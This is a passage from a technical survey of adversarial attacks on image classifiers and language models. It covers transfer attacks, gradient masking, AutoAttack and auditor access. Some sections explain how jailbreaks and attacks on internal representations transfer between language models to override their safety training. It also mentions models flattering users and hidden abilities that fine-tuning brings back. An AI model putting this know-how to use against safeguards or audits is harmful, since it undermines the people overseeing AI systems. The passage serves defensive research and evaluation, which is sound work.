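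Demontis and colleagues tested their analysis on a task of telling handwritten eights from nines and on a detector of malicious Android apps. For the digits, they trained targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 pictures, using six kinds of model, each in a more and a less flexible version. They compared three quantities with the results:

- **The size of the target's gradient.** Within each kind of model that has a gradient, the less flexible version had smaller gradients and was harder to attack. The comparison doesn't work across kinds, since the model with the largest gradients wasn't the easiest to attack.
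- **The angle between the gradients.** The larger the cosine, the more the perturbation built on the surrogate resembled a white-box one, and the closer it came to the same error rate.
- **The variability of the surrogate's loss.** This is how much the loss at a given picture changes when the surrogate learns from a different sample of the same kind of data. Surrogates with a steadier loss generally gave attacks that transferred better.

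An attack takes many steps to increase the surrogate's loss, so it can end at a peak that the target doesn't have. If a peak disappears when someone retrains the surrogate on new data, the target probably lacks it too. Demontis and colleagues found that less flexible surrogates had smoother losses and worked better on average, even when the surrogates were trained on a fifth of the data.

The formula doesn't cover models without gradients, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. Yet attacks built on most surrogates could fool the random forests trained on digits, because the trees depended on tiny thresholds. One tree split on whether a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack happened to raise that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Random forests were much harder to fool on the malware task, where the attacker could add at most 30 features to an app.

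The networks in these tests were also very small, with two hidden layers. In a large vision transformer, the gradient changes so much from one crop of the picture to the next that its value at a single point is a poor guide. Attacks that average over many crops or steps can transfer much better than we would expect from the angle between the two networks' gradients at the starting picture.

### The same function with different internals

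A surrogate has to behave like the target, but its internals can be quite different. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this distinction in a theorem.

Suppose a network turns an input $x$ into a list of $H$ internal numbers, its representation $\phi(x)$, and computes its output as a weighted sum of them:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

Now build a second network from the first with any invertible matrix $Q$, using the representation $\tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $\tilde{w} = Q^T w$. The matrices cancel, so the output is the same for every input:

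$$\tilde{f}(x) = (Q^T w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x) = f(x)$$

Any change to the input therefore has exactly the same effect on both networks, and every input attack transfers perfectly.

An attack on the representation instead adds a change $\delta$ to the internal numbers. This changes the first network's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $\tilde{w} \cdot \delta = w \cdot (Q\delta)$. These are equal for every $\delta$ only if $Q^T w = w$, meaning that both networks compute their output from the same internal direction.

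In the smallest example, the first network has two internal numbers and outputs the first of them. The second network stores the same two numbers in the opposite order and outputs the second, so both networks always give the same output for the same input. But adding 1 to the first internal number raises the first network's output by 1 and doesn't affect the second network's output.

To see how much of an attack typically survives, let $Q$ be a random rotation, possibly with a reflection. Within an $\ell_2$ budget $\epsilon$, the best attack on the first network's representation is $\delta = \epsilon\,w/\|w\|$, which moves the output by $\epsilon\|w\|$. The transfer ratio $R$ is the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first:

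$$R = \frac{\epsilon\, w \cdot (Qw)/\|w\|}{\epsilon\,\|w\|} = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\|w\|^2}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. A random rotation sends $w$ in a completely random direction, so $R$ behaves like one coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in $H$ dimensions. The squares of the $H$ coordinates add up to 1, so each has an average square of $1/H$. When $H$ is large, a single coordinate is close to normally distributed, and its average size is

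$$\mathbb{E}\left[|R|\right] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For $H = 4{,}096$, the width of many language models with seven or eight billion weights, that is about 1.2%. Half the time the effect even has the wrong sign. The average shrinks only with the square root of $H$, but the chance of a large ratio shrinks exponentially:

$$\Pr\left(|R| \ge t\right) \le 2e^{-(H-1)t^2/2}$$

With 4,096 dimensions, the chance that even a tenth of the effect survives is less than three in a billion.

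A network's exact weights and internal values are the most detailed knowledge an attacker can have of it, but they are also the least portable, because each network has its own internal coordinates. In the theorem, the gradient with respect to the input is the same for both networks, however different their weights. These differences therefore don't hinder an attacker who uses a surrogate's internals to find a change to the input, which is how the feature attacks in the previous section could transfer well.

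### Tests on real networks

Real networks differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, so the theorem needs experiments to support it. They trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, identical except for the random numbers used in training, and looked for a single perturbation that would make a network give 20 pictures of one class the same wrong label. Perturbations applied to the pictures worked about as well on the other networks as on the attacked one, or slightly less well. Those applied to the numbers inside a layer worked on the attacked network but rarely on the others, and neither making them larger nor attacking up to seven networks at once helped them transfer. The first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks haven't diverged much by then.

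Experiments on language models gave a similar result. Text attacks were already known to transfer between these models, but Gupta and colleagues bypassed the text and optimised internal numbers that they fed directly into a model. Among eight independently developed models, these attacks mostly failed on any model except the one they were built for. They did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model that had received different amounts and kinds of further training. Cosine similarities between the representations of those versions were above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. The attacks varied a lot from run to run even on the original model, so their failure to transfer is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

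Gupta and colleagues investigated why two earlier studies had failed to transfer image attacks between vision-language models. They optimised text attacks on two models at a time from a group of 16 and tested them on the other 14. Success ranged from zero to 100% and tended to be higher when the models contained the same language model. They suggest that image attacks behave differently because a separately trained component, the projector, translates each picture into the language model's internal representation, and each model's projector does this differently. A perturbed picture would then act like a change to that representation. When they skipped the projector and optimised its output directly, the attacks could transfer.

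But treating pictures as internals is an analogy, since a picture is an input to the whole model. The theorem guarantees perfect transfer only between models that compute the same function, and these models don't. The previous section also described altered pictures that fooled commercial models. Gupta and colleagues point out that the successful image attacks tended to have narrower aims, such as one particular answer, while the failed ones sought a single picture that would override a model's safety training for any request. They don't know which difference matters most. Another likely reason the attacks on commercial models worked is that the public encoders used as surrogates may resemble the targets' own.

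### Similar representations in language models

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open models from three families using jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer if it worked reliably on the first model and if the two models had similar representations. None of the very similar pairs shared only a few weaknesses, though some dissimilar pairs also shared many.

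Training one model on another's answers to harmless requests raised both the similarity of their representations and the rate of transfer. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the training also changed how the models behaved in general, so the experiment doesn't isolate the representations as the cause.

This is compatible with the theorem, in which input attacks transfer however different the representations are, because the two groups measured similarity differently. Angell and colleagues checked whether two models place the same harmless prompts close together, and rotating a model's representation doesn't change that. The rotated copy in the theorem would count as identical by this measure, yet its cosine with the original would be close to zero. To transfer, text attacks and attacks on the internal numbers both need models that organise inputs in a similar way, but attacks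 on the internal numbers also need the models to use the same coordinates.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) found that, in four models, attacks transferred better when they moved the target's internal representation further away from a single direction associated with refusing. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether an attack on one would work on the other.

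Ball and colleagues also found that attacks transferred better from a model with stronger safety training to one with weaker safety training than the other way round. The angle between two gradients is the same in both directions, so in the first-order condition such an asymmetry has to come from the target's own sensitivity and margin.

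## How much stronger is an attacker with full access, when measured side by side?

The success rates so far come from separate experiments with different targets, perturbation budgets and query limits, so the differences between them are a poor measure of how much an attacker gains from knowing a target's weights. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared 14 black-box attacks with AutoAttack, the standard and mostly white-box test, on the same ImageNet classifiers. All the attacks were untargeted and used 5,000 images and a perturbation budget of 4/255.

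### The same targets for every attacker

The targets were an ordinary ResNet-50 and nine hardened networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The nine included a ResNet-50 with plain adversarial training and Swin-L, a vision transformer with almost 200 million parameters, which held first place. Its developers had combined adversarial training with large-scale pretraining and heavy data augmentation.

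Ten of the attacks use only surrogates. LGV, the best of these against the undefended network, trains its surrogate a little longer at a high learning rate and uses 40 snapshots from that extra training as an ensemble. Square Attack and SignFlip query only the target, at most 1,000 times per picture, and SignFlip uses only the label the target returns.

The remaining two attacks are hybrids. BASES, the attack from *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, adjusts the weight given to each of ten surrogates over about 20 queries. TREMBA trains a generator on four surrogates, then uses up to about 4,000 queries to search for the generator input that works best on the target. All the surrogates in this round were ordinary networks.

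| Attack | What the attacker uses | Undefended ResNet-50 | Hardened ResNet-50 | Hardened Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | The target's gradient and scores | Not reported | 43.8% | 26.0% |
| Square Attack | The target's scores | About 79% | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| SignFlip | The target's label | 40% or less | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| TREMBA | Surrogates and scores | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| BASES | Surrogates and scores | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
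| Best transfer attack | Surrogates only | 90.1% | 2.9% | 1.1% |

On the undefended network, an attacker who had never sent it a query succeeded nine times in ten. No attack can exceed 100%, so the weights could have added at most ten percentage points. (They may have added less. The results for Admix, another transfer attack, are 99.95% in one table and 77.90% in another with the same settings.)

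The results are very different for hardened models. On the hardened ResNet-50, AutoAttack succeeded 2.7 times as often as Square Attack and 12 times as often as the best attack with surrogates. On Swin-L, the ratios were 3 and about 20. The first-order condition from the previous section predicts this pattern, because a hardened target's loss rises so slowly that an attack needs a gradient closely aligned with the target's own.

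On both hardened networks, attackers gained more from the real target's scores than from an ordinary surrogate. Labels helped much less than scores. With 1,000 queries, the label-only attack SignFlip did only slightly better than the attacks with surrogates.

Djilani and colleagues tested whether the weak attacks had failed for lack of resources. Quadrupling the computation and query budgets raised TREMBA's success rate on the hardened ResNet-50 to only 5.2%. A larger perturbation budget of 16/255 raised it to 32.7%, but every transfer attack still succeeded less than 20% of the time.

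### Where the 79% comes from

Djilani and colleagues give Square Attack's success rate on the undefended network for two different settings, so the figure should be read with some care. In one place they write that the rate dropped from 79.04% on the undefended ResNet-50 to 16.06% on the hardened one. In another they say Square Attack reached 79% after they raised the perturbation budget to 16/255 and doubled the number of queries. None of their tables contains the figure.

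If the 79% describes the undefended network, the budget was probably 4/255. When Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Square Attack on a ResNet-50 at that budget, the median attack took 213 queries, so a limit of 1,000 should cause some attacks to fail. At 16/255, attacks on an undefended network should succeed almost every time. If the 79% instead describes the hardened network at 16/255, then feedback alone is very effective even against a hardened network when the attacker may make visible changes.

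### What AutoAttack measures

AutoAttack contains Square Attack, so its lead in the table might not come from the gradient alone. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, built it from four attacks and count a picture as broken if any of them succeeds:

- **Projected gradient descent with the usual cross-entropy loss.** It starts with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls, so nobody has to choose a step size.
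- **The same method with a different loss.** It runs once for each of the nine likeliest wrong classes.
- **FAB.** This attack uses gradients to look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, again for nine classes.
- **Square Attack**, with 5,000 queries.

The second loss deals with a flaw in cross-entropy. When a model gives the correct class a score very close to 1, the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks almost to zero, and the computer may round it to exactly zero. A developer can cause this by multiplying all the logits by a large constant, which leaves every label unchanged. Croce and Hein divide by a gap between logits to cancel the constant:

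$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by ten multiplies the top and the bottom by ten, so the ratio stays the same. (The version in AutoAttack aims at a particular wrong class and differs slightly.)

Croce and Hein also report how each of AutoAttack's four attacks did alone. One hardened ImageNet classifier labelled 63.4% of 1,000 pictures correctly before any attack. The best gradient attack reduced this to 27.7%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 27.6%. The other three caused only one more picture to be misclassified, so the gradient was enough for nearly all of AutoAttack's success on this network. Square Attack alone reduced accuracy only to 46.8%, less than half of AutoAttack's reduction,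 although it had five times as many queries as Djilani and colleagues allowed.

The gap is smaller on small pictures. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack broke about four fifths as many pictures as AutoAttack with the same 5,000 queries. This fits the theory described earlier, since an ImageNet picture has 49 times as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 picture. But the perturbation budget was also twice as large on CIFAR-10, which may explain some of the difference. The ranking can also reverse, as it did on handwritten digits.

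### A hardened surrogate for a hardened target

Ordinary surrogates are a poor match for hardened targets, so Djilani and colleagues repeated the attacks with hardened surrogates. For the attacks that need a single surrogate, they compared an ordinary and a hardened network of the same design, WideResNet-101-2. The table shows the success rates of five attacks with each kind of surrogate.

| Attack | Undefended ResNet-50, ordinary surrogates | Undefended ResNet-50, hardened surrogates | Swin-L, ordinary surrogates | Swin-L, hardened surrogates |
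|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum method | 51.6% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.9% |
| Ghost networks | 49.4% | 18.0% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| LGV | 87.4% | 81.3% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% | 67.5% | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| BASES | 81.1% | 17.9% | 1.3% | 12.6% |

With a hardened surrogate, the plain momentum method did as well on Swin-L as Square Attack had with 1,000 queries. The surrogate was a convolutional network and Swin-L is a transformer, so they had little in common besides the hardening. BASES did better, with about 20 queries, but its surrogates now included Swin-B, a smaller relative of the target from the same developers. Few attackers would have such a close match. Even BASES succeeded less than half as often as AutoAttack.

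LGV is the exception because its extra training undid the surrogate's hardening. LGV and "ghost networks" started from the same hardened network, but AutoAttack fooled LGV's snapshots on every picture, whereas the altered copies that make up the ghost networks kept an average accuracy of 51.5%. LGV then behaved like an attack with an ordinary surrogate, strong on the undefended target and weak on Swin-L. This is good evidence that the surrogate's robustness mattered, since both surrogates had the same design and original training.

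Djilani and colleagues also compared gradients on 1,000 pictures. Hardened targets had gradients closer to those of hardened surrogates than to those of ordinary surrogates, even when the designs were very different.

Hardened surrogates lowered the success rate against the undefended target by an average of 35 percentage points. Awad and colleagues had found that hardened surrogates gave a small advantage against an undefended target, but they used milder hardening and four times the budget, so both results may hold for the networks tested.

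An attacker therefore gains a lot from knowing whether the target is hardened, which doesn't require access to its weights. The same point applies to the defence that did best against AutoAttack, which combined a hardened network with an ordinary one. AutoAttack succeeded against it on only 25.5% of pictures. BASES with ordinary surrogates succeeded on 4.8%, but that was almost four times its rate on Swin-L, probably because those surrogates resembled the ordinary network in the combination.

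Many defences do much less than adversarial training to stop black-box attacks. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) tested nine of them against attackers who adapted to the defence. On each of two image datasets, seven of the nine improved accuracy under attack by less than 25%.

### How unfair comparisons change the ranking

The attackers in these experiments had unequal resources. Square Attack could send 50 times as many queries as BASES but had no surrogates, while BASES had ten. Suya and colleagues found that such differences can decide which attack looks best.

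Suya and colleagues re-examined ODS-RGF, an attack that uses four surrogates to choose its queries. Its inventors had shown that it needed fewer queries than Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates simply by running an ordinary transfer attack first, then using Square Attack only on the pictures where that attack failed.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
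|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer attack, then Square Attack | 100% | 117 |

Most of the benefit came from having surrogates at all, and the new method used them less effectively than the simple combination did. Djilani and colleagues didn't try this combination on hardened targets. On Swin-L, BASES with hardened surrogates and Square Attack, run separately, could together break at most 21.2% of pictures, less than AutoAttack's 26.0%. Starting one attack from the other's result might do better.

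Running time can also change how attacks rank. Researchers usually compare transfer attacks after the same number of steps, although some attacks take much longer per step. In a targeted attack, a method that combined momentum with random resizing did slightly worse than a more elaborate method after 100 steps. But it was nearly twice as fast, and it did better when Suya and colleagues gave each method 30 minutes per batch of images. Its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough.

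However, a transfer attacker cannot reliably tell when to stop. The attacks fooled the surrogates on every picture almost immediately, but their success on an undefended target kept rising long afterwards. On a hardened target, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the loss on the surrogates kept growing. An attacker who could query the target would see which version of the picture worked.

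Extra information doesn't always lead to a better attack. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to services that reveal only the top label and its score, and it easily beat the existing method for that setting. Yet SignFlip, which ignored the score, usually did better than both. Existing attacks can use the score badly, although an ideal attacker could never lose by learning it. Attacks can also make poor use of the weights. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models whose developers had tested them with full access, and found lower accuracy than the developers had reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

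*TransferBench* (2025) makes similar criticisms of earlier tests of attacks that combine several surrogates with a few queries. Those tests didn't account for how much the choice of surrogates affected the results, left out hardened targets, and didn't check whether the queries were necessary.

### Defending against transfer and query attacks at once

A defence against one kind of black-box attacker may do nothing against another. For instance, query monitoring isn't designed to stop transfer attacks (*On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, 2026).

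Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, found that the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step, can have opposite effects on robustness to transfer and query attacks. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, lowering it improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, while raising it improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28%.

Their explanation is that a higher learning rate tends to produce a smoother model, one whose gradient changes less as the input changes. Let $c$ be the amount by which the loss must rise for an attack to succeed, $g$ the gradient at the original picture, and $\sigma$ the largest curvature of the loss there, which measures how quickly the gradient can change. Zimmer and Karame use an earlier result that a successful perturbation $\delta$ must have a size of at least

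$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{c}{\|g\|} - \frac{2\sigma c^2}{\|g\|^3}$$

If $c$ is 0.3 and the gradient has length 1, a curvature of 0.1 guarantees that the attacker needs a change of at least 0.282. With a curvature of 1, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.12. An attacker who can find the right direction therefore has to make a larger change against a smoother model.

An attacker with only a surrogate depends on the same perturbation direction working on both models. Surrogates are usually smooth, and their gradients agree better with those of a smooth target, so a rougher target is harder to attack through a surrogate. But roughness doesn't protect against an attacker who has the target's weights, because the bound applies to that attacker too.

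Zimmer and Karame searched for combinations of learning rate, batch size and other settings that balance the two effects. Some of these combinations compared well with adversarial training and with compressing the input images. Models trained and run across several machines gained the most. Adversarial training avoids part of this trade-off because it also makes the gradient smaller, which hinders both kinds of attacker.

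### How much access auditors need

An outside auditor looking for failures in an AI system has much the same problem as an attacker. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers of leading systems had mostly limited external auditors to sending queries and reading the answers, and argues that this isn't enough for a thorough audit.

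Their most general reason is that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. They give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a language model flatters its users by adjusting its answers to their politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect examples in which the model doesn't adjust its answers. With access to the internals, the auditor can test whether the model's representations distinguish conservative from liberal users at all. If the representations don't, that is stronger evidence that the model won't flatter users this way.

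Auditors with the weights can also retrain the model slightly, which can reveal harmful abilities that queries may never uncover. Developers often train a model to stop showing such an ability without removing it, and a small number of new examples can bring it back. An auditor who sees only the final answers also can't tell the model's own behaviour from the effects of filters around it, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documentation, training data and internal test results, which help them decide where to look.

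They also argue that white-box attacks are stronger, and that many black-box attacks are indirect versions of them. Djilani and colleagues later measured this difference for image classifiers. An auditor who ran only Square Attack on Swin-L would have found failures on 8.7% of images, while AutoAttack found them on 26.0%. On the undefended ResNet-50, an auditor with either kind of access would have reached the same conclusion. These experiments suggest that auditors restricted to queries miss the most failures in systems that developers have already worked to protect.

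The comparison may not carry over to language models. Text consists of separate symbols, so an attacker can't follow a gradient in tiny steps as they can with pixels. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective, but they argue that the two approaches find different failures. White-box searches find strings of apparent gibberish that break a model's safeguards and that someone writing natural sentences would be very unlikely to try.

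*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for testing from outside and treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because such access provides concrete evidence about the particular system. The same tests work whatever the system's design, and auditors can repeat them easily. The results also show how the system would behave, whereas a finding about its internals needs a further argument to connect it with behaviour. Casper and colleagues accept that methods for interpreting internals are still imperfect.

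The two positions are closer than they sound, because *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open when an audit needs more than the minimum access. That depends largely on what the audit is for. An auditor can estimate how often a system gives bad answers to ordinary users by sampling its answers, but has more reason to ask for the weights when testing how badly the system could fail under attack.

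The main objection to giving auditors more access is that the model or the developer's trade secrets could leak. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work at the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, under confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. Auditors could also run tests remotely through an interface that never releases the weights. Designing such an interface is still an open problem, because some internal measurements might let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore propose a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a particular request.

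## When does trial and error beat following the gradient?

On the hardened ImageNet classifiers, attackers who followed the gradient did far better than those who could only send queries. On some other models, trial and error does better, and random changes fool the model on pictures where gradient descent fails. The usual cause is gradient masking, in which the gradient is useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist.

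### How a gradient can disappear

For example, the classifier with four weights gave the input (0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.25) a score of 0.30, using the weights (0.5, −1, 0.25, 2). Suppose its developer adds a first step that rounds every input number to the nearest multiple of 0.05. These four numbers are already multiples of 0.05, so the score stays at 0.30. But the rounding now removes any tiny change to them. All four entries of the gradient are therefore zero, and a white-box attacker who follows its signs doesn't change the input.

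The classifier is no safer than before, because a change of 0.1 is exactly two rounding steps and rounding preserves it. A black-box attacker who raises the numbers by 0.1, one at a time, sees the same five scores as in the original example, works out the same four signs and flips the label.

To get past the rounding, an attacker has to try changes large enough to cross the flat parts. ZOO's changes of 0.0001 are too small, so it would also measure a slope of zero. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that gradient masking often defeats black-box attacks like this, which estimate the gradient from small differences.

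Developers can mask a model's gradients by accident. According to *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), they can easily build a model whose useful gradients are missing, too small or hidden by noise, and then mistake the failed attacks for robustness.

### The defences that fell in 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common this mistake was. They described three ways a defence can spoil the gradient and how an attacker can get around each one.

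| Problem | Typical cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradient | A step such as rounding, which has no useful slope | Run the model as usual, but use a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient |
| Random gradient | Random changes to the picture or the network on every run | Average the gradient over many runs |
| Vanishing or exploding gradient | A long loop of computations before the classifier | Rewrite the problem in variables that avoid the loop |

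The first repair is simplest when the defence cleans up the picture with some function $g$ and passes the result to an ordinary classifier $f$. A clean-up should leave normal pictures almost unchanged, so $g(x) \approx x$, and its slope is roughly 1 on a large scale even if it is zero or undefined at every point. The attacker therefore computes

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

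In the rounding example, this means ignoring the rounding and reading off the four weights.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose developers had argued they resisted white-box attacks. Seven relied on spoiled gradients. The repaired attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. The other two defences, both forms of adversarial training, withstood the attacks.

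Thermometer encoding, one of the broken defences, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The developers combined this with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own white-box attack. A transfer attack did more damage without the weights, lowering accuracy to 67%. Athalye and colleagues lowered it to 30% by replacing the encoding's sudden steps with ramps when calculating the gradient. Adversarial training without the encoding kept accuracy at about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the network weaker. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack used in its training, which hadn't prepared the network for a stronger one.

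Another defence randomly resized and padded each picture. The best attack its developers tried left the model with 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed an attack on the full range of random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by averaging the gradient over random samples of those choices.

### Why a black-box win is a warning sign

If a researcher's black-box attack does better than their white-box attack, the white-box attack is weaker than it could be, because an attacker with the weights could have run the black-box attack too. The white-box test then overstates the model's robustness.

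Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing gradient-free and gradient attacks picture by picture, because an average can hide pictures on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the leaderboard of the same name, describes an automatic version of this check, in which the AutoAttack software prints a warning if the gradient-free Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient attacks. A model with a reported accuracy of 52.4% under attack prompted this rule. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.5%, and Square Attack accounted for more than ten points of the drop. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced accuracy to 7.4%.

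Researchers also compare white-box and black-box attacks to argue that a model's gradients are sound. *Fluently Lying* (2026) tested an unusual object detector and found that transfer attacks did almost nothing while white-box attacks had extreme effects, the opposite of what gradient masking would produce. But transfer attacks can also fail because the surrogate is a poor match for the target, and the paper left query attacks for later work.

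A large gap between one-step and many-step attacks is a less dependable sign of masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes this sign because such a gap means the gradient at the original picture gives a poor direction. However, an ordinary, undefended ResNet-50 in Wang and colleagues' benchmark also had a large gap.

### Square Attack against gradient descent

Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the reversal on a handwritten-digit network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes. They tested it with $\ell_2$ changes, where researchers already knew that gradient descent did badly because of masking. The black-box attacks had 10,000 queries per picture. The table shows the network's accuracy under each attack, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

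| Attack | $\ell_2$ budget 2.0 | Budget 2.5 | Budget 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, 1 start | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| Gradient descent, 10 starts | 67.4% | 51.3% | 29.8% |
| Gradient descent, 100 starts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandit method | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

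At a budget of 2.0, gradient descent with the target's weights and 100 starts left 59.8% accuracy, while a single run of Square Attack left 16.7%. The other three black-box attacks did worse than gradient descent with 100 starts, so avoiding the target's gradient wasn't enough to beat it. The bandit method still relies on an estimated gradient, and SignHunter changes every pixel by the same amount, which leaves little of an $\ell_2$ budget for each pixel. Square Attack can concentrate large changes in a few places and keep the ones that work.

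More starts help gradient descent because each start is a random trial. On a different digit classifier, trained with a defence called clean logit pairing, gradient descent with one start reduced accuracy to 62.4%, while 10,000 starts reduced it to 4.1%. Square Attack reduced it to 6.1% in one run of up to 20,000 queries. With enough random starts, the white-box attacker caught up on that network but needed much more computation.

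### A 2026 case: classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers with rewards instead of correct labels. The network guessed a label and received a reward of 1 if the guess was correct. Half the time, the training procedure replaced the guess with a random one. The resulting classifier was almost as accurate as an ordinary one on normal CIFAR-10 pictures (88.5% against 90.7%).

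Gradient descent worked poorly against the reward-trained network. On the ordinary network, the gradients at successive steps pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8. On the reward-trained network, the cosine was low or even negative, around −0.2, so the attack's steps kept partly undoing earlier ones.

The table shows a small convolutional network's accuracy under each attack. The perturbation budgets differ between attacks, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

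| Attack | Ordinary training | Reward training | Adversarial training | Reward and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 5.0% | 55.8% | 5.0% | 48.6% |
| AutoAttack's first gradient attack | 15.4% | 16.7% | 24.9% | 36.3% |
| Square Attack | 11.6% | 12.0% | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| Transfer from the ordinary network | 5.8% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 30.9% |

Reward training alone gave almost no protection. Its 51-point advantage under plain gradient descent shrank to less than one point under Square Attack, and adversarial examples built on the ordinary network fooled the reward-trained network more than nine times in ten. AutoAttack's gradient attack also nearly closed the gap, so the gradient still held useful information that the plain attack, with its fixed steps, had failed to extract.

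The first result was also high enough that it should have raised suspicion. That test used an $\ell_2$ budget of 7.0, which is 14 times the standard one for CIFAR-10 and enough to move every colour value by about 32 steps out of 255. If a network keeps more than half its accuracy under such large changes, it is more likely that the attack failed to find the changes that would fool it than that the network is robust.

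Combined with adversarial training, the defense kept 32.4% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 19.6% for adversarial training alone, and its advantage was larger under transfer attacks. Neither attack uses the target's gradient, so gradient masking can't easily explain these gains. Zou and colleagues suggest that the flatter loss also slows random search.

The gain would probably shrink under stronger attacks. AutoAttack normally runs its attacks in sequence, so the Square Attack figures probably include the earlier successes of the gradient attacks. If so, Square Attack broke roughly another 2–3% of the pictures on each of the four networks, which would trigger the warning every time and suggests that the gradient attacks weren't at full strength. Zou and colleagues also didn't try an attack designed for reward-trained networks, and the 2018 defences were broken by attacks designed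 specifically for them. Reward training also took about 15 times as long as ordinary training.

### Why gradients help less with text

The gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, but an attacker who changes a text has to replace whole words or letters.

*HotFlip* (2017) introduced a white-box attack that uses the gradient anyway. It targeted classifiers that read text letter by letter, and changing one letter could be enough to cause an error. *OutFlip* (2021) writes out the version for words. Each word is a list with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, all zeros except for a single 1. Replacing word $a$ at position $i$ with word $b$ lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. If $v$ is that change and $L$ the loss, then

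$$L(x + v) - L(x) \approx \nabla_x L \cdot v = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ib}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ia}}$$

The estimate would be accurate for moving 1% of the way from "good" to "fine", but an attacker has to replace the whole word, and the loss may curve along the path. Suppose that going a fraction $t$ of the way through one swap changes the loss by $0.5t - 0.6t^2$, and going the same fraction through another changes it by $0.1t + 0.4t^2$. At the start the slopes are 0.5 and 0.1, so an attacker following the gradient would choose the first swap. When $t = 1$, however, the first swap has lowered the loss by 0.1 and the second has raised it by 0.5. An attacker who tried both would choose the second.

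The gradient is still useful for making a shortlist. A 20-word sentence and a vocabulary of 30,000 allow about 600,000 single swaps, and one backward pass estimates the effect of them all. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) explains that HotFlip then uses a beam search to look for several changes that work well together. This search keeps the best few partial solutions at each stage and extends each of them.

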